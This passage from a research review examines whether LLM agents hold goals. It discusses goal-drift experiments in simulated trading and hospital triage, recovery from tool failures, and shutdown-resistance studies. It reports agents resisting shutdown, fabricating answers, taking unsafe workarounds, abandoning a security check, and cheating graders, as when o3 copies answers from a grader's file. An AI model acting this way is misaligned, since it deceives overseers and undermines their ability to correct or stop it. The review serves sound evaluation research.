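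The games are also quite alike. In each, a player chooses a number from 0 to 10 and sees the effects on money and the environment. Someone who holds the data-similarity account could have expected behavior to carry over between them. They might also have expected a gap between the games and the elicitation tasks, if players in the training text tend to maximize their earnings in strategic games, while people asked about sharing tend to give generous answers. The study doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't compare models by size or training method, so it can't show whether consistency across settings is rising.

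### Predictable without a single end

A forecaster who knows that a model is generous in elicitation tasks and selfish in games can predict its behavior in both, even though no single set of preference weights fits both. Personality psychologists have long debated a similar problem in people, whose behavior depends on the situation as well as their character.

Suppose two children shout equally often, so their average scores for aggression are the same. One shouts when other children tease him but is polite when adults correct him. The other ignores teasing but shouts when adults correct him. Neither behaves the same way everywhere, but anyone who knows how each child reacts to each situation can predict both children well, without finding a single goal that explains both the shouting and the politeness.

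An older view of personality is closer to goal attribution. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) describes Gordon Allport's idea that a trait can produce responses that look different but serve the same function. An agreeable person might comfort a friend or accept a compromise, depending on the situation. This resembles means-variability, and it helps forecasters predict behavior in a new situation by considering which response would serve the same function there.

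An if-then pattern is less useful for predicting behavior in new situations. Knowing how the first child treats classmates and adults doesn't tell us how he will treat a younger brother, unless we know whether the brother is more like a classmate or an adult. In this respect, the pattern is more like the data-similarity account. The pattern could also come from a single goal nobody has identified. For example, if the child wants standing among his classmates, we can expect him to ignore teasing when no classmate is watching.

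In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in four language models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that run a model as an agent. They gave each system a standard personality questionnaire under neutral conditions and again after describing one of 12 situations to it. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as getting divorced or losing a job.

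Under neutral conditions, the personality scores barely changed over five trials. Changing the situation shifted them by different amounts in different systems. In some places, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored up to 10 points higher on openness and extraversion, on scales with a maximum of 60. The AutoGen framework's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several places. AutoGen was running GPT-4o-mini, whose own score typically fell by only about 2 points, so the framework seems to have caused much of the instability.

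However, Yu and colleagues measured questionnaire answers rather than actions, and they instructed the models to take the situation into account. If a model answers as a person in a bar might, it is arguably following those instructions.

To use an if-then pattern, a forecaster also has to know which feature of the situation matters. The models in Abels's games may have become selfish because the prompt described a strategic interaction, or because they had to trade off several objectives. These two explanations predict different behavior in a questionnaire with the same trade-offs. Abels and colleagues suggest distinguishing between them by varying the number of competing objectives independently of how the task presents the outcomes.

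## Do agents keep an assigned goal over a long task?

An agent's instructions come at the start of a record that grows with each message, tool result and action. The model processes the whole record before each step, so after thirty steps the assigned goal may be a few lines followed by many pages of other text. Goal drift is a gradual departure of the agent's behavior from that goal. If it happens, predictions based on the instructions will be accurate at first but get worse as the task goes on.

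### A fund manager under pressure

To measure drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt (the instructions at the top of the record) assigned one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent received a budget, a list of stocks and accurate growth forecasts, and could look up each company's emissions. Stocks that served one goal hurt the other, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was serving.

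The researchers then applied pressure toward the other goal, without telling the agent to change its goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were earning more, or get an email from a stakeholder who wanted better returns. Some messages were just distracting technical questions. If the agent gave in, it received news articles praising the fund's new direction.

The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

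The four models in the study date from 2024, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. When the system prompt simply stated the profit goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models from the same developers. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in all four.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary goal until the fund reached a certain size, then notice this and switch to cutting emissions. The models drifted more after a longer profit phase, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps. The models failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

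### Does the agent copy its own record?

Arike and colleagues point out that under pressure alone, an agent can stay on course by repeating what it did in the first quarter, so a score of zero could come from repetition. After a switch, the agent has to act differently from everything in its record, so repeating past actions would take it off course.

The researchers tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were too far back. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). Most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

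Next, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift now rose with the number of random replies, which is what we would expect if models copy the behavior they see in their record. The models that drifted most in the original test also tended to drift most here, but most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

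They also had each model continue from the other's record of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's temporary phase than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong stocks after its own temporary phase, bought some after GPT-4o mini's. These differences were usually not significant either, but they raised the question of how a stronger model responds to a weaker one's record.

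### Taking over a drifting run

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied that question in newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each trading experiment used ten random seeds, which set the available stocks and the pressure messages.

Their score describes the portfolio at a given step:

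drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

With $70 million in aligned stocks and $30 million in misaligned ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the agent sells the misaligned stocks and reinvests the money in aligned ones, its drift returns to 0, whereas Arike's cumulative score can't return to 0. An agent that held only cash would score 0.5, even though it had bought no misaligned stocks.

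Under the original pressure, with profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then had other models add ten steps to a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted toward green stocks. The system prompt still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini and Sonnet usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Every model started from the same record, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results depend on its contents.

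In the goal-switching test, models had a lasting goal of profit and a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 16 or 32 steps. The newer models consistently noticed when to switch. After 32 steps, most had low drift, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Sonnet did not. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have switched, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently reached zero drift in the 16-step version, and only GPT-5.1 did in the 32-step version. GPT-5.1 was the only model that stayed resilient across the trading tests.

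The other models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. But in one run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that profit was now its only objective, named two green stocks as prime candidates for sale, and kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". It looks more like the model misunderstood what it was allowed to do than that it changed its goal.

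Unclear instructions account for some drift too. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently in the takeover test but struggled when the researchers removed the line about existing holdings. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, found a larger effect with a DeepSeek model that sent emails for a simulated asset manager while its boss kept asking for more recipients. The agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when the system prompt didn't say who was eligible, and in two or four of 15 when it did (the paper gives both figures). An agent can't really drift from a limit it was never given, so the 13-of-15 result mostly shows what happens when a company doesn't state its purpose.

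Obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict with the user didn't predict resistance to drift. Menon's group tested this by adding a user message that contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while both versions of Gemini usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B was the next most likely to follow the system prompt after the GPT models, but it was among the models most prone to drift.

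### When the model may prefer the other goal

The second setting was a hospital emergency room, with five seeds per experiment. The agent had to order a queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones, however ill they were. The pressure came from reports of deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity. Drift was the share of insured–uninsured pairs in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in line and the other is last, two pairs are wrong and drift is 0.5.

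Over 45 steps of pressure alone, the standard version of Gemini and the thinking version of Sonnet drifted, while the other newer models mostly kept to their goal. Taking over an earlier run caused less drift than it did in the trading test. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after inheriting a run in which GPT-4o-mini had been under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini failed to recover fully after inheriting a goal-switching run. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simply easier than managing a portfolio.

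Drift in this setting means putting sicker patients first, which many people would consider right. A high drift score therefore doesn't show whether the model was confused or was acting on a value it learned in training.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found better evidence that such values matter. The researchers gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, along with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but violated it in every run by the ninth request. When the instruction was to do the check and the comments argued for skipping it, the model hardly drifted.

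Copying might explain why this drift continued, but it can't explain how it began, because the early record contained only examples of obedience. The results also varied a lot between models. On the same task, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never drifted, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in only one run. In another experiment, however, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy. The comments accumulated as the agent worked, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer task from that of more pressure.

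### Does thinking help?

Menon's study includes two models that ran both with and without written reasoning before each action. The table compares the versions in each setting.

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Trading, pressure only | Both near zero drift | Both near zero drift |
| Trading, takeover | Thinking drifted less | Thinking drifted less |
| Goal switch after 16 steps | Thinking drifted less | Both near zero drift |
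| Goal switch after 32 steps | Both drifted | Both had low drift |
| Takeover, 16-step switch | Thinking no better | Only thinking recovered fully |
| Takeover, 32-step switch | Neither recovered fully | Neither recovered fully |
| Goal reversal | Only thinking switched reliably | Both switched |
| Contradictory user message | Thinking followed the system prompt more | Thinking no better |
| Triage, pressure only | Thinking drifted more | Thinking drifted less |
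| Triage, takeover | Both recovered | Both recovered |
| Triage, takeover after a switch | Both recovered | Only thinking recovered fully |

Thinking helped each model in four of the eleven settings, but only the plain trading takeover was among the four for both. In some of the others, the standard version already did so well that thinking had nothing to improve. The one clear case of harm was Sonnet in the triage test. Perhaps reasoning about a queue in which critically ill patients die gives a model more opportunity to object to its instructions, but nobody has tested this. (Since each pair is one model in two modes, the comparison is about reasoning during the task and says little about the training that taught it.)

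Thinking may help mainly by making a model less inclined to trust its record. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern with mistakes. Models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and larger models were no better. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) also fits this explanation. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of their responses, versus 3–15% for the comparison models. But on two of the benchmarks, both groups planned and kept track of goals about as often. These benchmarks consisted of single questions, so they are only loosely comparable to long tasks.

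### An old goal or an old pattern?

In the goal-reversal test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to require low emissions and continued for ten more steps. They counted a model as switching if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten steps was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet consistently failed to switch.

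Nobody told the model about the change. It rereads its record at each step, and the record then contained an instruction to minimize emissions followed by 15 quarters in which an agent had ignored it. In one run, the thinking version of Sonnet treated this as its own mistake and wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". The standard version, in the same position, ranked the stocks by growth and bought more oil shares.

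The standard version may have behaved this way because it adopted profit as a goal and kept pursuing it, or because it continued the pattern in its record without pursuing any goal. The difference matters to a company that updates an agent's instructions halfway through a task. An agent still pursuing the old goal might find new ways to achieve it, while one continuing a pattern should stop once someone clears the record.

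A simple test would be to give the model the new instructions and the same portfolio, but no history. If it then cut emissions, its earlier behavior must have depended on the history. That would rule out a standing preference for profit, though the history might still have led the model to adopt profit as a goal temporarily.

A better test would change how the agent can make a profit. For example, it could remove the growth forecasts so that the agent could earn money only by lending out shares with a tool it had never tried. An agent that wanted profit should learn to use the tool, while one continuing a pattern should keep buying shares. In the existing transcripts, Sonnet noticed that two stocks were no longer available and chose the best of the rest, so it wasn't repeating particular purchases. But it could have been following the rule "buy whatever has the highest forecast" rather than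 pursuing profit.

Researchers could also fill the record with a pointless routine, such as buying stocks in alphabetical order. If the model continued that as readily as it continued seeking profit, imitation would be enough to explain both. Arike's nonsense replies were a crude version of this test. Testing the switch from emissions to profit would also help, because a model that prefers profit should make that switch easily, while one that copies its record should fail to switch in either direction.

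Examining a model's internals might eventually provide more direct evidence of whether it keeps its goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* reports that researchers could often read a model's next sub-goal from its internals even when its output failed to carry it out. In some of these cases, strengthening the components that carried the sub-goal corrected the output. If the same method worked in the trading simulation, it could show whether a model that kept buying oil stocks had represented the new goal at all.

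Agents also tend to continue an inherited course of action outside investing. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents which rarely took prohibited actions on normal tasks often continued a prohibited course of action that another model had begun.

### Remembering the instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems the company found while using a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training specifically for this produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". It gives no figures and doesn't describe the training or the test, so outsiders can't judge the size of the improvement. Still, the report suggests that practice at long tasks hadn't been enough to make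 the models keep to their instructions. Someone who holds the data-similarity account could have expected both the weakness and the improvement from targeted training.

"Remembering" an instruction could mean still having access to it or still applying it. Many agent programs shorten a long record by summarizing it, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that the summary can leave out a standing rule, after which agents break it. In other cases, the rule is still available but no longer affects behavior. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats this as a separate failure, because a model may be able to recall a constraint without applying it.

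A model can also keep following some of its instructions but stop following others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules before a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 always included a required incident number, but it obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and only 33% at turn 16. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules throughout.

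Gamage attributes the decline to other text competing for the model's attention. Imitation might also contribute, since each reply with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points is a less obvious example. If prohibitions also weaken in real agents, an agent could keep pursuing its assigned goal after it stops obeying the limits on how to pursue it. Formatting rules are weak evidence for this, though, because models have little reason to treat them as important.

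### Longer and more realistic tasks

Some changes over a long task aren't gradual. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of agent steps, and interrupted copies of them with unrelated questions. After a long session, a model that would normally deny having a favorite programming language might name one. In a comparison of 23 models on one session, 17 became noticeably less like their usual assistant selves. The shift often appeared by the earliest point the researchers measured and didn't keep growing. Whether a model was a reasoning model didn't predict the shift well. This is a change in manner, and an agent can become chattier without abandoning its task.

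*VibeLifeBench* (2026) tested more recent models on long timelines of everyday tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0% of checks in the first third of the timeline and 37.7% in the last third, and the other six models' pass rates also fell by roughly 10 to 15 points. Some of that decline could be goal drift, but an agent that still has the right goal will also fail more checks if later tasks are harder or depend on work it got wrong earlier.

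## Do agents trained for long tasks find another way when blocked?

The drift experiments mostly put pressure on an agent's goal. An obstacle leaves the goal alone and blocks the usual way of reaching it, which makes it the most direct everyday test of means-variability. (The falling tower tested only persistence.)

Suppose the refund agent needs a table of exchange rates and the download fails. It could send the same request again, look for the rates elsewhere, ask the user for them, or stop. The best response depends on the obstacle. Retrying makes sense if the server is briefly overloaded. If the company has shut the server down, the agent should use another copy of the table if there is one, and otherwise ask for help.

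A forecaster who uses goal attribution therefore expects the agent's response to depend on what each obstacle allows. One who uses the data-similarity account expects the agent to repeat whatever earned reward after similar-looking errors, even if it won't help this time. That forecaster would also be less surprised if the agent responded differently because of an irrelevant change in how the error appears.

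*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error and the advice about it the same but changing where they appeared in the conversation. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the record and described it in a note instead, Llama models had severe trouble stopping after errors they couldn't fix. Keeping the failed call and adding the same note as a new user message avoided the problem. Since both versions described the same error, a stable goal doesn't easily explain the difference. However, these models are fairly small, and the best placement varied between them.

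### Retrying is easier than finding a new route

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested chat-tuned models on 830 questions, with a library of 4,450 functions for finding the answers. The researchers disabled a function the model needed and told the model to try another. There was always another route to the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.4% to 41.1%. Larger models were generally more accurate but not more resilient to the blocked function.

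The models may have looked for another route but been bad at finding one. In more than half of each model's failures, the right function never appeared in its search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to each question, blocking one of them barely reduced its accuracy.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks that required chains of simulated tools. The researchers made selected tools fail. Some failed tools returned an error message, while others returned a wrong result without warning, such as a negative number of items in stock. To recover, a model had to retry, switch to another tool, or stop if the task could no longer be completed. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover.

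| Fault | Clears on retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The models usually recovered when an error message appeared and repeating the action was enough, but they recovered much less often when they had to do something different. If we attribute a goal to a competent agent, we would expect it to find another way noticeably more often than these models did.

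The warning also made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there were no faults, but only 49% when there was a visible fault that would have cleared on retry. With the warning, it completed 75.5% of tasks with that kind of fault, so it evidently could recover but often didn't unless prompted. The warning helped less when the visible fault was permanent, raising the model's success rate from 27% to 39.5%.

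Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery from errors. The two gains aren't quite comparable, because the recovery average includes silent errors that models often fail to notice. The models also come from several developers, so size isn't the only difference between them.

Practice at recovering from tool failures seems to help a little. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 reasoning model on customer-service tasks with unreliable tools. On new retail tasks with tool failures, its success rate rose from 20.1% to 26.4%, while its performance with working tools hardly changed. Giving the original model notes on which tools could replace others and when to retry helped more, raising its success rate to 36.9%.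 Tools failed unusually often, in up to 40% of calls, so these low success rates don't represent normal use.

### Do reasoning models recover more often?

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a more realistic test with real files, databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Each task had an alternative route. A run could end in a correct answer, an honest failure, or a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact.

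| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

DeepSeek-V4 is a reasoning model and the Llama models are chat-tuned, so the table fits the idea that reasoning training improves recovery. But these models also differ in age, developer and general ability, and we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

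Kaynar's group also ran all four agents without written reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so written reasoning apparently helped the agents avoid making things up.

When a permanent fault was visible, agents retried the identical call three or more times in only about 8% of runs, and most of those runs ended in an honest failure. Incomplete data caused more trouble. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An agent that doesn't notice an obstacle has no reason to look for a way around it, so this kind of failure is weak evidence about its goal.

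In one variation, the researchers let agents change a locked file's permissions, which they couldn't do before. DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. It took the new route when it could, which is a clear example of means-variability. The smaller Llama model's rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%, but it may have lacked the skill to take that route, so the gap doesn't show that it was less committed to the task.

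### Can agents tell when a task is impossible?

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 impossible tasks by removing tools that several strong models had all used to solve the originals. Human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible. The researchers prompted each model to judge first whether it could do the task, and to stop if it couldn't. The nine models tested wrongly continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks.

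The researchers ran three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off, which is a better comparison than one between different models. Reasoning reduced wrong continuations from 76% to 61% in one model and from 72% to 58% in another, but increased them from 40% to 45% in the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try, whereas with reasoning off it more often just said that it lacked the tool.

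Size had no consistent effect either. Larger Qwen3.5 models were better at stopping, but Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the 70B version. Cheng and colleagues think each developer's training choices matter more than size, though they didn't test this.

Some models correctly answered tasks that were supposed to be impossible. In 91 of 100 such cases that the researchers checked, the model had called none of the required tools. Cheng's group suspects the models had memorized answers to these public benchmarks. If so, the data-similarity account predicts their behavior better than the assumption that they were working out whether the task was possible.

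### Continuing after the evidence is in

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents do after they have seen that they can't finish alone. The researchers took solvable bug-fixing tasks and added ordinary problems, such as read-only files, missing software packages or a temporary fault. Eight models had up to 80 steps per task. For each problem that didn't clear on retry, the researchers specified in advance what evidence would show an agent what was wrong. For read-only source files, for example, a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions was enough.

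On tasks that required outside help, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. In about 4% of runs, an agent tried a workaround that the researchers classed as unsafe, always after it had the evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never ran out of steps, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often did. The Qwen3-Coder models rarely ran out, because they usually submitted their work and marked it as unverified.

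When the researchers added a tool for requesting human help and instructions to use it for lasting problems, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after the evidence fell to 17.5. A small drawback was that ten runs asked for help with a temporary fault that another attempt would have cleared.

An agent that wants the bug fixed should ask for help once that is the only way left to fix it, so the improvement fits goal attribution. But the agents may also have stopped earlier because the new instructions told them to. The 39 extra calls are hard to interpret too. They had no obvious downside for the agent, and without the help tool, nobody was available to unlock the files. An agent that strongly wanted to finish might reasonably have tried things that were unlikely to work.

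Chen's group attributes the excess persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. The data-similarity account could support a similar explanation, since an agent rarely rewarded for stopping would be unlikely to learn to stop. But the experiment doesn't compare training methods, and the large differences between the eight coding agents suggest that such training doesn't always have this effect.

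OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, while its model for long tasks often kept trying. This fits the idea that long-horizon training increases persistence, but the company selected the cases and published no rates. The earlier models may also have stopped because they were less capable and ran out of ideas, not because they were less persistent.

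### Stopping when someone says to stop

Agents can keep trying after it is no longer useful in two situations. The agents with read-only files still had a worthwhile goal but couldn't achieve it alone. In other cases, an agent could finish the task, but the people in charge no longer want it to. These cases are closer to the devaluation test, in which the outcome loses its value.

Shutdown tests can create this second situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through math problems until a notice warned that they would soon be shut down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it then answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

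The initial instructions were ambiguous because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown should take priority. After the researchers told the models to comply with the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the researchers clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

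Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also cites follow-up work by a Google DeepMind team on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they said the model was being shut down so that a more capable one could replace it, which is hard to reconcile with a strong goal of self-preservation.

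The high initial rates look more like persistence at an assigned task than an attempt to survive, at least in GPT-5 and o3, because both models changed their behavior when the instructions made clear that finishing no longer mattered. Grok 4 responded less to what the researchers wanted, though the strongest instruction still nearly eliminated its persistence.

The coding agents had no such instruction and had to infer from refused edits that further attempts were pointless. Models may be better at stopping when told to than at working out for themselves that they should. To test this, researchers could give the same agent the same read-only files and, in half of the runs, tell it after the second refused edit that only an administrator can unlock them. If the agent stopped only in those runs, its problem would be inferring that further attempts are pointless. If it kept trying even after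 being told, it would be persisting regardless of whether another attempt could help.

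## Is the training method or greater capability the cause?

Newer models are generally more capable than older ones and have also had more reinforcement learning, so comparing released models can't separate the effects of the two.

Suppose researchers block the usual route in a task and give two models 100 attempts each. A chat-tuned model still reaches the goal 30 times and a reasoning model 60 times, so the reasoning model looks twice as good at pursuing the goal. The researchers then repeat the test but show each model an alternative route. The chat-tuned model succeeds 50 times and the reasoning model 90 times.

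Relative to its ability, the chat-tuned model's pursuit is 30/50 = 0.60, and the reasoning model's is 60/90 = 0.67. (This is Everitt's ratio without the correction for random success.) If the reasoning model's ratio had also been 0.60, it would have succeeded 54 times. So about 24 of its 30 extra successes come from greater ability and 6 from stronger pursuit.

Even those 6 are doubtful. With 100 attempts per condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two ratios more than half the time. A model that is shown the route also doesn't have to search for it, so a model that searched hard but badly would get a low ratio because it lacked skill.

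### Turning thinking on and off

Some models can run with or without written reasoning. Comparing the two modes keeps the model's size, age and training the same, and it has overturned at least one finding.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured, among other things, whether models in emotional support conversations hold back advice when someone just wants to be heard. On a 10-point scale, three reasoning models scored about 2 points below chat models from the same developers. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning appeared to make models worse at holding back advice.

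The researchers then switched thinking on and off within 11 models, using the same conversations in both modes. None of the models got significantly worse with thinking on, and three got significantly better. The average change was +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.57). Huang's group withdrew the earlier claim because the first comparison had not separated the effect of reasoning from the other differences between the models.

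Emotional support is very different from coding with a missing test tool, but the same mistake is easy to make with agents, for example when comparing how DeepSeek-V4 and the Llama models recovered from tool faults.

Huang's result is evidence that writing out reasoning doesn't make models worse listeners. However, reasoning training might still do so, because any lasting effect of that training would be present in both modes.

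In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) prevented models that had learned to reason from writing any reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the models' answers remained just as alike. Training had made the answers alike, and comparing the models with and without written reasoning would have missed this.

Turning thinking mode off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per competition math problem with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting for a Gemini 3 model still allows a little reasoning. A small difference between modes could therefore mean that the researchers compared a lot of reasoning with somewhat less.

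Some behavior seems to be the same with thinking on or off. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models gave sources with impossible statistics almost as much weight as sources with valid ones in both modes. But in the goal-drift tests, the effect of thinking varied by model and task.

### Following one model through training

Researchers can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. This comparison does capture lasting effects of the training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The hypothesis is that a model becomes more sensitive to its beliefs about its grader as the run continues, because tracking the grader earns reward under almost any scoring rule.

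But a model usually also becomes more capable during such a run. If later checkpoints adapt better to their grader, they may be more inclined to seek reward, or just better at working out what the grader checks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would still need to estimate the most each checkpoint can do.

A related design applies reinforcement learning to only some copies of the same model. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 runs of an agent trained only to imitate examples with 100 runs of a version that also had reinforcement learning. The second version used general-purpose shell commands less (13.9% of tool calls, down from 22.6%) and specialized tools more. It also checked its own work more and recovered better from errors, although recovery remained its weakest skill.

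This is some of the more direct evidence that reinforcement learning on agent tasks improves recovery. However, the study counts a recovery when an agent solves a task after a failed command. Like the 30 and 60 successes in the invented example, this measure doesn't separate persistence from skill.

The starting model matters too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave several models the same training in an environment where they could cheat. Qwen3-8B cheated at a rate of 0.03 after imitation training and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Other models differed considerably from it, so a result from one starting model may not hold for another.

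### Matching models on capability, or varying their size

Another approach is to find models that are about equally capable but had different training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs, that they could complete honestly or through a shortcut. One shortcut was to read a file meant for the grader. These are two of the closest matches:

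| Model | Task success | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their success rates are close, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain why one cheated more than twenty times as often as the other.

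It's less clear which part of the training explains the difference. Thaman stresses that the models' whole post-training differs, not just the amount of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may have learned to cheat from its rewards, but it also wasn't trained on the examples of good conduct that V3 learned to imitate.

Matching models by success rate has a weakness, because cheating can raise that rate. In one run, o3 copied the answers from the grader's file, and the benchmark counted the task as both solved and exploited. A model that often cheats may therefore be less capable than its success rate suggests.

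Thaman also reports that within each of four companies, the model trained more heavily on reasoning cheated more. The Anthropic comparison is weak because it treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other, although Sonnet 4.5 can also reason before it answers. Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate of zero suggests that reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model cheat.

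Researchers have also done the reverse, varying size while keeping the training method fixed, and found mixed results on error-incoherence in the Qwen3 models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* varied both, comparing thinking and chat-tuned models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between the two kinds of model persisted at every size for the three reasoning behaviors that thinking training amplified most. It closed in larger models for behaviors that the training had hardly changed, and the largest chat-tuned models matched or exceeded the thinking ones on those behaviors.

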